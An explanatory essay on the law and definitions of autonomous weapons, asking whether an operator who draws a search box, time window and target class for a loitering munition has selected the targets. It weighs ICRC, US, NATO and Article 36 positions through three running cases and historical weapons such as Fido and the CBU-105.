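# Does Drawing a Search Box for a Drone Count as Human Target Selection?

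## What the operator decides and what the drone decides in a search-box strike

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can wait or search over an area before diving on a target. With many models, a pilot watches the video feed and steers until the last seconds. Some models can also finish the attack without a pilot. The operator marks a search box on a map, sets a time window during which the drone may attack, names a target class (a general kind of object, such as tanks), and then launches the drone. If the drone's sensors detect something that matches a stored description of that class, the drone dives on it without anyone looking at the object first.

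Governments and humanitarian organisations disagree about how to describe such a strike, and their definitions of an autonomous weapon system depend mostly on the verb "select". The US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), applies the term to a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same wording in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Yet *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, finds no authoritative or agreed account of what selecting a target involves. An operator who draws a search box may therefore have selected the targets or left the selection to the drone, depending on what "select" means.

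### The strike step by step

The example from here on is a search box of 4 km by 5 km (20 square kilometres), with a 30-minute window and the target class "tanks and armoured personnel carriers". An armoured personnel carrier is a protected vehicle that takes infantry to the fighting. The operator enters these settings before launch and can also exclude areas from the box, such as a village or a stretch of road where friendly troops are moving.

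The drone's sensors register heat, shape, radar return or movement, so a category such as "tank" must be defined in those terms. That definition is the target profile, the stored pattern that sensor readings must match before the weapon strikes. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that scrutinises new weapons, uses the anti-personnel mine as a simple example. A typical mine's entire profile is a weight of more than 10 kg bearing on it. A profile for armoured vehicles is far more elaborate but serves the same purpose.

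Engineers normally build the profile well before the mission. Article 36 accepts that a commander need not know the profile's sensor values, as long as they understand what will set the weapon off. People who take no part in the mission therefore help define the target.

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human input to strike. It may happen at launch or later, when the drone reaches the edge of the box. An operator with a working radio link may still be able to call off the attack, but this does not postpone activation, because the strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time.

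In Sari's sequence for weapons of this kind, the drone searches the designated area, its sensors detect an object, its software compares the readings with the profile, and the drone strikes if they match. An ordinary NATO operation against a planned target has more stages. Staff check that the proposed target is lawful, the command approves it, and the crew confirms that the object in view is the approved one. In a search-box strike, the match replaces those checks on the individual vehicle. If several vehicles match at once, the software needs a rule for ranking them. If none matches before the time window ends, the drone must stop searching. The ICRC wants weapons to carry a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where the user cannot reliably switch them off.

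An object can match the target profile without being a tank. Article 36 describes the profile as only ever an approximation of human intent, since it covers everything that produces the right sensor readings. A profile based only on engine heat would match both an enemy armoured vehicle and a civilian lorry. Designers can narrow the profile, but the drone then becomes more likely to miss real targets, such as a tank with a cold engine or one under camouflage netting.

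Designers could also store a profile of things the drone must not hit, so that a medical emblem on a vehicle, for example, blocks the strike. Unlike an excluded area, which needs only accurate navigation, a no-strike profile depends on recognition, which can fail when an ambulance's markings are dirty or hidden. Article 36 also objects that such a profile pushes civilians to identify themselves to the weapon, even though the law presumes in cases of doubt that they are civilians.

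### Three other ways to carry out the attack

Armed forces could attack the same tank in at least three other ways, and in each a human decides something that drawing a search box leaves undecided.

| Arrangement | What the operator fixes | What the sensors settle | Last human input needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinates | The point of impact and the time | Nothing about the target | Release of the weapon |
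| Homing on a locked target | The particular vehicle | The exact point and moment of impact | Lock and launch |
| Search, then wait for approval | Box, window and class, then the particular vehicle | Which candidates reach the operator | Approval of the strike |
| Search box | Box, window, class and excluded areas | Which vehicle, where and when | Activation |

A bomb that flies to fixed coordinates needs no target profile. The commander judges that the target is at a certain spot and applies force there, or in Article 36's phrase to a "where and when", whereas a search-box drone applies force to a "what". If the target is a tank and it drives off, the bomb still lands on the empty spot, but the drone may follow the tank or find another vehicle that nobody had in mind.

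With homing, the operator selects one vehicle and the weapon's sensor tracks it as it moves. Some loitering munitions can continue the pursuit after the radio link fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do this. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a pre-defined target, since the sensor refines the point of impact but does not choose the object. This boundary can blur, because some homing weapons acquire their target only after launch, when the sensor switches on near the place where the operator expects the target to be. Sari observes that if the user widens this area and lets the sensor take any member of a class inside it, the weapon gradually becomes one that searches for targets itself.

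Search with approval is the arrangement most similar to a search-box strike. The drone flies the same pattern over the same box and makes the same comparison, but it then shows the candidate to the operator and waits for approval. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the chief executive of Anduril, an American arms manufacturer, said its Altius drones worked this way, although they could reportedly carry out the whole attack unaided. The same aircraft could therefore fly under either arrangement, depending on a software setting and a standing order, and inspecting the airframe would not reveal which arrangement was in force.

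### One example in three cases

A search box can rest on very different knowledge of what is inside it, and three versions of the running example keep these apart.

In Case 1 the operator has just seen one tank, perhaps through a scout drone's camera, and shrinks the box around it to, say, 500 m by 500 m, which reduces the area from 20 square kilometres to 0.25. The window and the target class stay the same.

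In Case 2 the box keeps its full size. A scout reported a formation of six tanks there 20 minutes ago, and the operator wants to destroy that formation. The tanks may have stayed, scattered to seek cover or left. Just Security uses a very similar scenario, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation has broken up by the time the swarm arrives.

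In Case 3 the operator knows of no particular vehicle in the box. The operator may have good general reasons to expect some, such as a road that enemy armour often uses, but the launch is not based on a sighting.

Case 1 looks much like homing on a locked target, except that the drone carries no record of the tank that the operator saw. Any tank or armoured personnel carrier in the small box would match the profile, including one that drove in after the operator looked away.

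The drone has the same box, window, class and profile in Cases 2 and 3, and its software makes the same comparison. Only the operator's knowledge and purpose differ. Anyone who holds that the human selects the targets in Case 2 but not in Case 3 must therefore base that distinction on what the operator knew and intended.

The ICRC writes, in a sentence that recurs in this debate, that users of autonomous weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike. The claim about knowledge fits Case 3 exactly and Case 1 rather badly. By saying that users "do not choose", the ICRC already takes a side on the disputed question of whether drawing a search box counts as target selection.

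### The rules of war and the disputed question

Three rules of the law of armed conflict bear on every version of the example. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the first edition of the paper discussed above, sets them out:

- **Distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
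- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** require constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, a duty known as target verification, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not one or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" here means practically possible in the circumstances, military considerations included.

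An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks and armoured personnel carriers generally qualify by nature. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers qualifies only by use, and only while that use lasts. The running example uses a tank to keep the question of who selected the target separate from whether anyone may attack it.

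The answer affects which weapons any new rules would cover. A group of governmental experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention. Its draft text of June 2026, which Sari quotes, excludes a system if the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". When a drone searches a box and dives on a vehicle that matched the profile, whether the exclusion applies depends on who selected that vehicle, the operator or the drone.

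One view is that the human selects the target by fixing its type, the place and the time, and the drone only carries out that decision. Another is that the machine selects it, because nobody had singled out that particular vehicle until the sensor readings matched. A third is that the human selects the category and its limits, while the machine selects the individual object within them.

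## The case that the human has selected the targets

An operator who launches a drone into a search box has already decided to destroy enemy armour in that place during a set half hour, and on this view that decision is the selection of targets. The operator also chose the purpose of the attack, and the drone cannot widen the box, extend the time window or switch to a fuel lorry because hitting it would be more useful than hitting a tank.

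How armed forces recognise mistakes supports the same conclusion. American policy defines an "unintended engagement" as a strike that hits people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", and the United States repeated this definition in a 2024 submission to the UN. If the drone in Case 3 destroyed a tank that nobody had seen, the operator would report a success, but would report an error if it hit a school bus. The operator would judge both strikes by what they had decided before launch, so the tank was arguably a target before the drone found it.

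The drone's own contribution can also look too mechanical to count as selecting. Sari reports a 2018 British statement about weapons such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. Britain said that such a weapon can detect a target from parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. By that standard, a search-box drone only detects. The Geneva experts later discussed a definition under which scanning an area and matching objects with a stored profile is "identification". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, omits the definition but lists "identify" and "select" as separate functions. If matching is identification, a defender of this view can argue that the operator did the selecting earlier, by drawing the box.

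The full argument is a reconstruction. The US government has stated some parts of it, and Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, stated others in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Neither concludes that drawing a box selects every tank inside it, and Work puts weapons that search a box in the opposite category.

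### Fido and the CBU-105

The best evidence for the argument comes from weapons that armed forces accepted long ago. The Mk-24 torpedo, known as Fido, entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it into the sea, where it used underwater microphones around its middle to detect, locate and track a German U-boat until impact. Nobody steered it after release. Yet Work groups Fido with weapons that home in on a target a person has selected.

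Fido is close to Case 1. The torpedo followed sound, so it had no record of the particular U-boat, just as the drone has no record of the particular tank. If Fido's user selected the U-boat, a person can select a target and leave a sensor to find it again.

The CBU-105 is an American air-dropped weapon that the US military deployed in 1999 and used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its dispenser guides itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 submunitions, known as skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle and attacks it without human involvement. Nobody decides which vehicle each skeet will hit, or whether a given vehicle will be hit.

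Work says that one CBU-105 can ideally attack targets in an area of 1,500 by 500 feet (about 457 by 152 metres, or 0.07 square kilometres). He adds that a release from higher up can cover a group spread over 15 acres. He evidently means this as the larger area, but it is only about 0.06 square kilometres. Both figures come from Wikipedia, so they are best treated as rough. The skeets attack within seconds of their release.

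According to Work, the Department of Defense considers the CBU-105 semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its skeets are, because a person selects the group of targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the weapon is.

Work acknowledges that some readers of the US directive argue that the CBU-105 does not comply with it, since no operator selected the individual vehicles. He replies that the directive expressly lets an operator select a "specific target group", so once a person has approved an attack on the group, the weapon may destroy any vehicle in it. He also rejects a stricter rule as impractical, because if a person had to approve every skeet's attack, a single CBU-105 would need 40 operators, each with a few seconds to decide.

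The precedent shows that, in US practice at least, a person can select many vehicles at once without looking at each one. Someone who holds that the human selected the targets can ask why "the armour in this box until half past two" should not count as a selection if "the column on that road" does, since both descriptions identify vehicles by what they are and where they are.

Another of Work's examples suggests an answer. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo inside a mine anchored in deep water. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile one, the mine released the torpedo, which homed in much as Fido had. But the people who activated CAPTOR had no particular submarine in mind. Work therefore describes it as an autonomous weapon, though it isn't officially classed as one because the directive does not cover mines.

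He treats loitering weapons that search a "kill box" the same way, including the American missiles TASM and LOCAAS. He classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target or the specific group before activating it, and as autonomous if the weapon selects after a person activates it.

By that test, Case 1 resembles Fido and Case 3 resembles CAPTOR. Case 2 is harder to classify. Work's semi-autonomous category includes a missile version that the US military planned but never fielded. It would have carried six armour-hunting submunitions up to 190 miles, far enough for the target vehicles to move during its flight. But he describes the targets of such weapons as "concentrated", whereas kill-box weapons search for groups or classes of targets whose location is imprecise. Six tanks that a scout reported 20 minutes ago, somewhere in 20 square kilometres, could fit either description.

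The difference in scale also weakens the comparison. The box in Cases 2 and 3 is nearly 300 times the area that Work gives for an ideal CBU-105 attack, and the drone may search it for 30 minutes. The box in Case 1 is less than four times the CBU-105 area.

### What the United States has told the UN

American submissions to the UN and its Geneva talks contain much of the argument from the commander's decision but do not draw its conclusion. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) distinguishes using autonomy to hit a target the operator already has in mind from using it against targets the operator does not yet know about.

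As an example of a known target, the paper describes an operator who identifies an enemy anti-aircraft missile system and fires a missile at it. The missile compares radar emissions with a stored library, recognises the system and guides itself to it. In the American view, the legal analysis is almost the same as for a weapon without this function, because the missile carries out the operator's intention to strike a specific target or target group. That reasoning covers Case 1, and also Case 2 if the drone finds the formation the scout reported.

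The paper's examples of weapons used against unknown targets include a system that shoots down incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines at a mountain pass. The United States accepts that in such cases the commander "would not expressly intend to strike a specific target or target group". The commander can still act lawfully by intending to attack "potential military objectives", if the weapon is reliable enough and the other rules are met. This is Case 3. The commander's intention covers unseen tanks, but only as possible members of a class.

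In 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles that use the same idea. Under these articles, commanders would have to intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to use the weapon within places that are themselves military objectives. In its 2024 submission, the United States said the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators.

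That submission also distinguishes human judgement over the use of force from human control over the weapon. An operator who reflexively approves every strike the system recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. A defender of the human view can use this distinction to argue that an operator who spends an hour studying a valley before drawing a box may put more thought into what gets hit than one who approves a hundred video images in quick succession.

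The same submission, however, undercuts the claim that the human selects the targets. It repeatedly describes operators as relying on the weapon "to select and engage targets" and treats this reliance as what makes autonomous weapons fundamentally different. It also lists homing weapons that lock on after launch among those that can select targets. A year later, in a paper to the Geneva talks called *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the US government argued for leaving such homing weapons out of the definition. The paper's reason, in the passage Sari quotes, is that the operator generally expects the weapon to find "the target that the operator intends to strike". That reason does not apply to Case 3, where the operator has no intended target.

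More recent American statements concern responsibility. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports that the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation maintained that commanders and operators remain accountable. But commanders also answer for what their subordinates choose to shoot at, so the American claims about intention, judgement and responsibility could all be true even if the drone selected the vehicle.

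### Authorising an attack and picking its object

The main objection is that authorising an attack differs from picking its target. If a commander orders a tank crew to destroy any enemy armour in a valley before noon, the commander authorises the attack, but the gunner picks the vehicle. Work himself writes that American forces long ago gave weapons "their proxy" to select and engage targets, and a proxy acts on someone else's authority but still performs the act.

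The International Criminal Court also named the two acts separately in its 2019 judgment against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, where it described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Sari takes this to mean that selecting a target is the same kind of decision as deciding to attack. Someone who thinks the human selected the targets could use that reading to argue that the drone's pattern matching isn't selection, because it involves no decision. But a person can decide on an attack before anyone has settled what it will hit.

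Sari describes how the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approves whole categories of target before staff have found any individual one. If naming a class, a place and a period were enough to select a target, a council that approved tanks as a category would have selected every tank that NATO forces later destroyed in the operation. Selection would then happen much too early, and the word "select" would no longer distinguish what the council does from what the pilot does.

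The expert group's draft of June 2026 makes a similar distinction. Under one of its clauses, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Under the draft, then, an operator's choice of class is not enough to count as selecting the targets. The wording binds no government, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states meeting that November left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

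In Case 1 the objection has little force, because the operator picked out one tank and authorised an attack on it. The selection fails only if the drone hits something else. In Case 2 the operator picked out a formation of six tanks and wanted to hit any or all of them, so it need not matter which one the drone strikes, as with the CBU-105. But if other tanks have taken the formation's place, the operator did not pick those. In Case 3 there is an authorisation and a description, but nobody had picked out an object when the drone took off. The CBU-105 is a poor precedent for this case because its dispenser flies to a group that someone has already located.

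### When any tank will do

A defender can reply that no important choice remained once the commander had chosen the class of target. Someone who orders a dozen eggs has chosen what they want, even though the shopkeeper decides which eggs go in the box. Likewise, if the commander has good reason to destroy every tank in the area and no reason to prefer one, it doesn't matter how the skeets are distributed among the vehicles.

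Even if the operator did not select the tank, it does not follow that the drone did. When a race organiser announces that the fastest runner will win, neither the organiser nor the stopwatch picks the winner. The result follows from the rule and from how fast people run. According to this reply, a drone that checks vehicles against a profile is like the stopwatch, and the operator makes the only decision in the process.

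The stopwatch comparison works best when only one vehicle in the box matches. If three match and the drone has one warhead, the operator's instruction does not determine which one it will hit. That depends on the search path and how the software ranks candidates. People wrote that software, but the operator may not know how it will rank vehicles that nobody has seen yet.

A more serious weakness of the egg comparison is that eggs in a shop are alike in every way that matters to the customer, whereas tanks may differ in important ways. One may stand in an empty field, another may be beside an occupied house, and the crew of a third may be trying to surrender. A commander who knew these facts would care which tank was attacked. In Case 3 the commander does not know them, and so has less basis for saying "any of them" than a customer who knows the eggs are alike.

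The operator can narrow that gap before launch. If reconnaissance shows that civilians and friendly troops have left the area, and the operator excludes the remaining buildings and keeps the search window short, the operator may have good grounds for treating every possible match alike. The claim that the human selected the targets is then much stronger, even though nobody has seen a tank. The claim is weakest for a large box over a populated district, where the operator can name the class of target without knowing what an attack on a particular member of it would involve.

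The 2019 American paper also allows for a case in which the operator picks a definite object without knowing of any vehicle. A commander may deploy the weapon against an area that is itself a military objective, for example to divert enemy forces from it. A narrow mountain pass could qualify. The human has then selected the pass, and the drone strikes vehicles to close it. That reasoning would rarely cover all 20 square kilometres of the box in Case 3, particularly if a village lies inside it.

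## The case that the machine selects the targets

When the drone in Case 3 takes off, no particular tank is its target. Half an hour later, it has hit one tank in the valley and none of the others. On the view that the machine selects, "selecting" means singling out the thing that the weapon strikes, and only the drone does that in a search-box strike. The operator's decisions explain why the drone attacked a tank, but not why it attacked that particular one.

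### The ICRC's definition

The ICRC has developed this view in the most detail. Under its definition, a weapon works without human intervention if, after activation, a match between sensor readings and a generalised target profile triggers the strike. The weapon does not have to contain artificial intelligence.

The ICRC infers from this mechanism that users "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger the strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who and what else it will affect. In discussing attacks on people, it states that "target selection is performed by the system".

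That conclusion leaves the decision to attack with people. The ICRC notes that some supporters of these weapons describe them as making decisions, but replies that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both sides therefore agree that the operator ordered an attack on armour in the valley, but disagree about whether that order selected a target.

### How a profile differs from a chosen target

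A chosen target is a particular thing with a position, surroundings and a recent history, and a commander can ask whose it is, what it is doing and who is standing next to it. A profile is a description that any number of things can fit. If the enemy swapped a tank in the valley for an identical one overnight, the profile would fit the new tank just as well. If the enemy withdrew every tank, the operator could still launch the drone with the same profile, although there would be nothing in the box to select.

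Even a perfectly reliable target profile describes a kind of target rather than a particular one. Suppose the drone could never mistake anything else for an enemy tank, and five enemy tanks stood in the box. The operator's settings of box, window and class would not determine which of the five it hit. The ICRC's discussion of profiles can obscure this point because it mostly concerns mistakes. The ICRC considers a profile of an enemy submarine fairly safe, because a merchant ship is unlikely to match it. It considers a profile of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over much riskier, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks.

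Even if any of the five will do, picking one is still a choice, though a small one. Someone who takes a card from a fanned pack has selected it, even with no reason to prefer it to the others.

### What aircrews do in a kill box

A separate argument starts from how crewed aircraft have long operated. Work uses "kill box" for the area that a loitering weapon searches, but armed forces first drew kill boxes for crewed aircraft. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the term to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany laid a grid over the map to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery. In the 1991 Gulf War, each box was 30 nautical miles (56 km) in length and slightly less in width, according to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008). That is well over a hundred times the area of the search box in Cases 2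 and 3. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners called every square of the grid a kill box, and a controller could send an aircraft to one just to refuel.

The term now has a narrower meaning. Under *JP 3-09*, the 2019 American manual on joint fire support, a kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up, and without a controller clearing each attack. Restrictions on the box keep other friendly aircraft and ground troops out, so crews can strike quickly without hitting their own side. The manual calls a kill box "a measure, not a mission" and warns that it is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". Crews must still follow their rules of engagement and the law of war.

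Someone therefore still has to find the targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterland* (2020) describes how this works for aircraft that are already airborne and waiting for a task. A command post sends the crew to a specific target, a kill box or some other area, normally with a list of target priorities. The crew then searches, and should be ready to move to a backup target if it finds nothing. A commander who allows for that possibility has evidently not selected a vehicle yet.

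The crew must identify any vehicle it finds before attacking it. The joint manual only implies this by referring to the rules of engagement and the law. Fandom's wiki page *Kill box* explicitly lists positive identification among the duties that remain after a commander has opened a box.

Suppose a search-box drone replaces the aircraft and its crew. The box keeps the same edges and hours, and the priority list becomes a target class. The commander does the same thing as before. If the commander was not selecting individual vehicles when a crew flew the mission, it is hard to see why they would be when a drone flies it. The drone now does the crew's job of finding and choosing a vehicle.

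American military vocabulary gives this argument some support. *JP 3-03*, the joint manual on interdiction (attacks meant to disrupt or destroy enemy forces and supplies before they can be used), describes "targets of opportunity" as targets that planners identified too late, or did not select in time, for the deliberate plan. Crews on airborne alert may pursue unplanned targets like these in designated areas. In the military's own terms, then, a crew can attack a vehicle in the box even if nobody had selected that vehicle beforehand.

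The same manual also contains a good reply. Commanders may nominate categories of targets for attack as well as individual ones. In one example, a land commander nominates an enemy tank brigade and asks the air force to reduce it by 20 per cent in one planning period. Nobody needs to know in advance exactly where the tanks will be, and kill boxes can help the aircraft reach them. This is close to Case 2. Although it is natural to say that the land commander selected the brigade, whoever finds the tanks over the battlefield decides which fifth of it to destroy, not anyone at headquarters.

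Sometimes someone other than the attacking crew finds the target. Neuenswander and colleagues recount that in the Gulf War, American "killer scouts" supplied target information to the aircraft assigned to each box. The argument still holds in such cases, because it depends only on a person having found each target after the commander opened the box.

A more serious difficulty is that an aircrew that finds something shaped like a tank also judges whether to attack it. The crew may hold its fire because it notices that the soldiers beside the vehicle are surrendering, or that the vehicle is an armoured ambulance. A drone that matches sensor readings with a profile takes over the search and the choice of target, but not this judgement. The ICRC insists that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful, so it expects the operator to make that judgement before launch. If selecting a target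 means singling it out, the drone selects the target. But someone who thinks that selecting also includes judging whether to attack could say that nobody selects the target once the drone is searching.

### Who else holds the view

The ICRC presents its definition as widely shared, but attributes it to "many States" in its paper's summary and to "several States" in the main text. Shared wording proves little, since the US government uses almost the same words but draws different conclusions about particular weapons. However, the US also described weapons as selecting targets in its 2024 submission to the UN.

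Other governments' statements are mostly about human control and new rules, not about whether the operator or the machine selects the targets. In 2022 a group of 70 states told the UN General Assembly that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" when they use weapons. A government could sign that statement and still believe that an operator who draws a careful box has selected the targets. By a campaign group's count in 2023, more than 70 countries regarded a new treaty as necessary, but they could believe the same thing, so their support is not evidence that they think the machine selects the targets.

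That count comes from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in their 2023 review of the American directive. They want states to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. They would require meaningful human control over the use of all other autonomous weapons. That requirement makes sense only if a weapon can select targets while a person keeps meaningful control of it. For these groups, then, showing that the drone selected the tank would not settle whether the strike was acceptable.

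They also criticise the Pentagon for deleting several references to "control" from the 2023 directive. They think the word fits because it covers both a mental judgement and a physical act. By that reasoning, the operator in Case 3 may have judged the valley carefully but done nothing directed at the particular tank the drone destroyed.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic have broader reasons than the ICRC. They raise ethical, accountability and security concerns alongside legal ones, and they worry that American exports will spread these weapons. In its paper, the ICRC expressly leaves ethics, accountability and proliferation aside and argues from a legal difficulty, which is that the user must judge whether a strike is lawful when nobody has yet identified the target. This difficulty shrinks if the box contains no civilians and the targets are easy to recognise, but an ethical objection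 to letting machines pick targets would not shrink in the same way.

In 2021, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the ICRC's proposals and pointed to a UN report on fighting in Libya in 2020. The UN panel had described loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, that users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The word "find" matters because the user of an ordinary fire-and-forget missile already has a target, while these weapons supposedly had to find one. The panel wrote that retreating forces came under attack from remotely operated drones "or" these munitions, so the passage does not establish that any particular strike happened without an operator.

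### The objection from mines

If a weapon selects a target whenever a sensor reading sets it off, a landmine selects the lorry that drives over it. Many people will find this absurd, because the mine lies still and makes no comparisons, and the driver's route determines what it destroys.

Critics can add that the definition covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades. The ICRC's list includes mines, some loitering munitions, guns that defend ships against missiles, systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles, and sensor-fused munitions such as the CBU-105. The ICRC therefore counts the CBU-105 as autonomous, while the US Department of Defense considers it semi-autonomous.

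The ICRC says that mines set off by their victims can count as "rudimentary autonomous weapons", and it treats their history as a guide to regulating newer ones. In 1907 states agreed that naval contact mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. A year later most states banned anti-personnel mines altogether, but not anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy itself electronically. The CBU-105 does not qualify because it carries 40 skeets.

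The ICRC proposes similar treatment for autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that attack people directly. It would allow the rest within limits, including limits on area and duration. A drone that hunts tanks in an empty valley could remain lawful under such a treaty. A person can therefore say that the drone selects the tank without supporting a ban on the drone, so the broad definition does less harm than critics fear.

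Saying that a mine selects its target may still be a misuse of the word "select". With some mines, a soldier watches the road and sets off the mine by hand, letting a bus pass and pressing the button when a tank arrives. If engineers replace that mine with one that has a pressure sensor, no person selects the tank, whether or not the new mine does. The example is therefore stronger support for the ICRC's claim that users do not choose the target than for the claim that the system selects it.

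A search-box drone more plausibly selects its target than a mine does, because it travels, skips objects that do not fit the profile and may rank several that do. But if selecting requires understanding or purpose, neither weapon selects anything, and the ICRC has shown only that nobody selected the tank. The ICRC's definition avoids this problem by counting a sensor match as selection, but that will not persuade anyone who rejects the definition. The kill-box comparison gives them a better reason to think the drone selects, because it starts from work that people used to do.

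### When only one tank is in reach

The ICRC's definition appears to cover Case 1, because a match with a general profile still triggers the strike. The exception for weapons that lock on to "pre-defined" targets does not obviously apply, since the drone has no record of the tank the operator saw. The definition also does not mention the size of the search area.

The ICRC also says that the user does not know the specific target, and treats this ignorance as a result of how the weapon works. That claim fits Case 1 badly, because the operator can say with good reason which vehicle the drone will hit. The weapon works in exactly the same way in Cases 1 and 3, so the user's ignorance in Case 3 must come partly from the box and from what the operator knows about its contents.

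The argument from singling out does not support the claim that the drone selects the target in Case 1 either, since the drone, like Fido, only has to find its target again. The kill-box comparison leads to the same conclusion, since the crew would be flying to a specific target instead of searching an area. When the drone tells the tank from a barn or a burnt-out wreck, it is recognising something the operator has already chosen. Similarly, a friend asked to fetch the only red coat in a cloakroom doesn't choose the coat.

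This holds only while there is one tank to find. A tank moving at 20 km/h crosses the 500-metre box in 90 seconds, and the window lasts 30 minutes, so the tank the operator saw has ample time to drive out and another to drive in. If the drone destroys the second tank, that tank became the target only because it matched the profile. The drone would register no difference between striking the first tank and striking the second, and the operator might never learn which one it hit.

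## The case that selection is divided between human and machine

Sari thinks armed forces select targets in stages, starting with a large pool of possible targets and gradually narrowing it. An operator who sets a target class and a search box does some of that narrowing before launch, and the drone does the rest. The arguments so far instead treat selection as a single act that either the operator or the drone performs.

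Sari starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose one thing over others. This requires a set of alternatives, criteria for telling them apart and a decision. One person can supply all three in a moment, but a large organisation may spread them over many people and several weeks.

### How NATO narrows down its targets

NATO doctrine, Sari's main evidence, describes joint targeting as a "process of selecting and prioritising targets" and matching a response to each. When planners know about a target in advance, they use a procedure called deliberate targeting. An enemy tank repair depot, for example, would go through roughly these steps:

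1. The North Atlantic Council approves the categories of target that staff may consider.
2. Intelligence staff find the depot, establish where it is and what it does, and put it on a list of candidates.
3. Staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date.
4. A validation review decides whether the depot is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. If it passes, it normally joins the Joint Target List.
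5. Planners rank it against other targets, consider which weapons would work and estimate the civilian harm. The joint force commander then approves a final list in order of priority.
6. Just before the attack, the crew confirms that the building in view is the depot on the list. NATO calls this positive identification.

The depot could drop out at any of these steps, so it is hard to name one as the moment of selection.

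A tank that appears on a road during an operation leaves no time for all this. For such targets NATO uses dynamic targeting, which compresses the same checks into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Personnel detect a possible target (find), work out what and where it is (fix), and keep watching it so that the identification stays valid (track). In the "target" step, a person with the authority to approve the strike checks the rules of engagement and the expected civilian harm. The attack follows (engage), and the last two steps deal with its results.

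Sari expects the work of autonomous weapons to resemble the dynamic targeting sequence much more than the deliberate one, because the weapons only have to find, locate and attack members of a class that people have already approved.

### Which steps the drone takes over

In principle, a weapon could run the whole process itself, from discovering targets to validating them. Sari considers this unrealistic for now because the weapon would need something like the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters, as well as judgement about which sources to trust. Even the UN panel's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya does not show a weapon running the whole process.

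At the other extreme, a missile that homes in on a vehicle the operator has already chosen does not select a target. Sari says typical mines do not select targets either, because they do not choose between alternatives. His account therefore avoids the landmine objection.

Search-box drones fall between these extremes. Sari's model case, a weapon sent to search an area for a certain type of enemy vehicle, is Case 3. Applying the dynamic sequence to all three cases gives the following division.

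| Step | Case 1: one observed tank | Case 2: reported formation | Case 3: no known target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the class | Human | Human | Human |
| Find | Human, then the drone again | Human, then the drone again | Drone |
| Fix | Human, then the drone again | Human for the formation, drone for each tank | Drone |
| Track | Drone, after a gap | Drone, after a gap of at least 20 minutes | Drone, once it has found a tank |
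| Approve the attack | Human, for that tank | Human, for the formation | Human, for any tank in the box |
| Confirm the object before impact | Drone | Drone | Drone |

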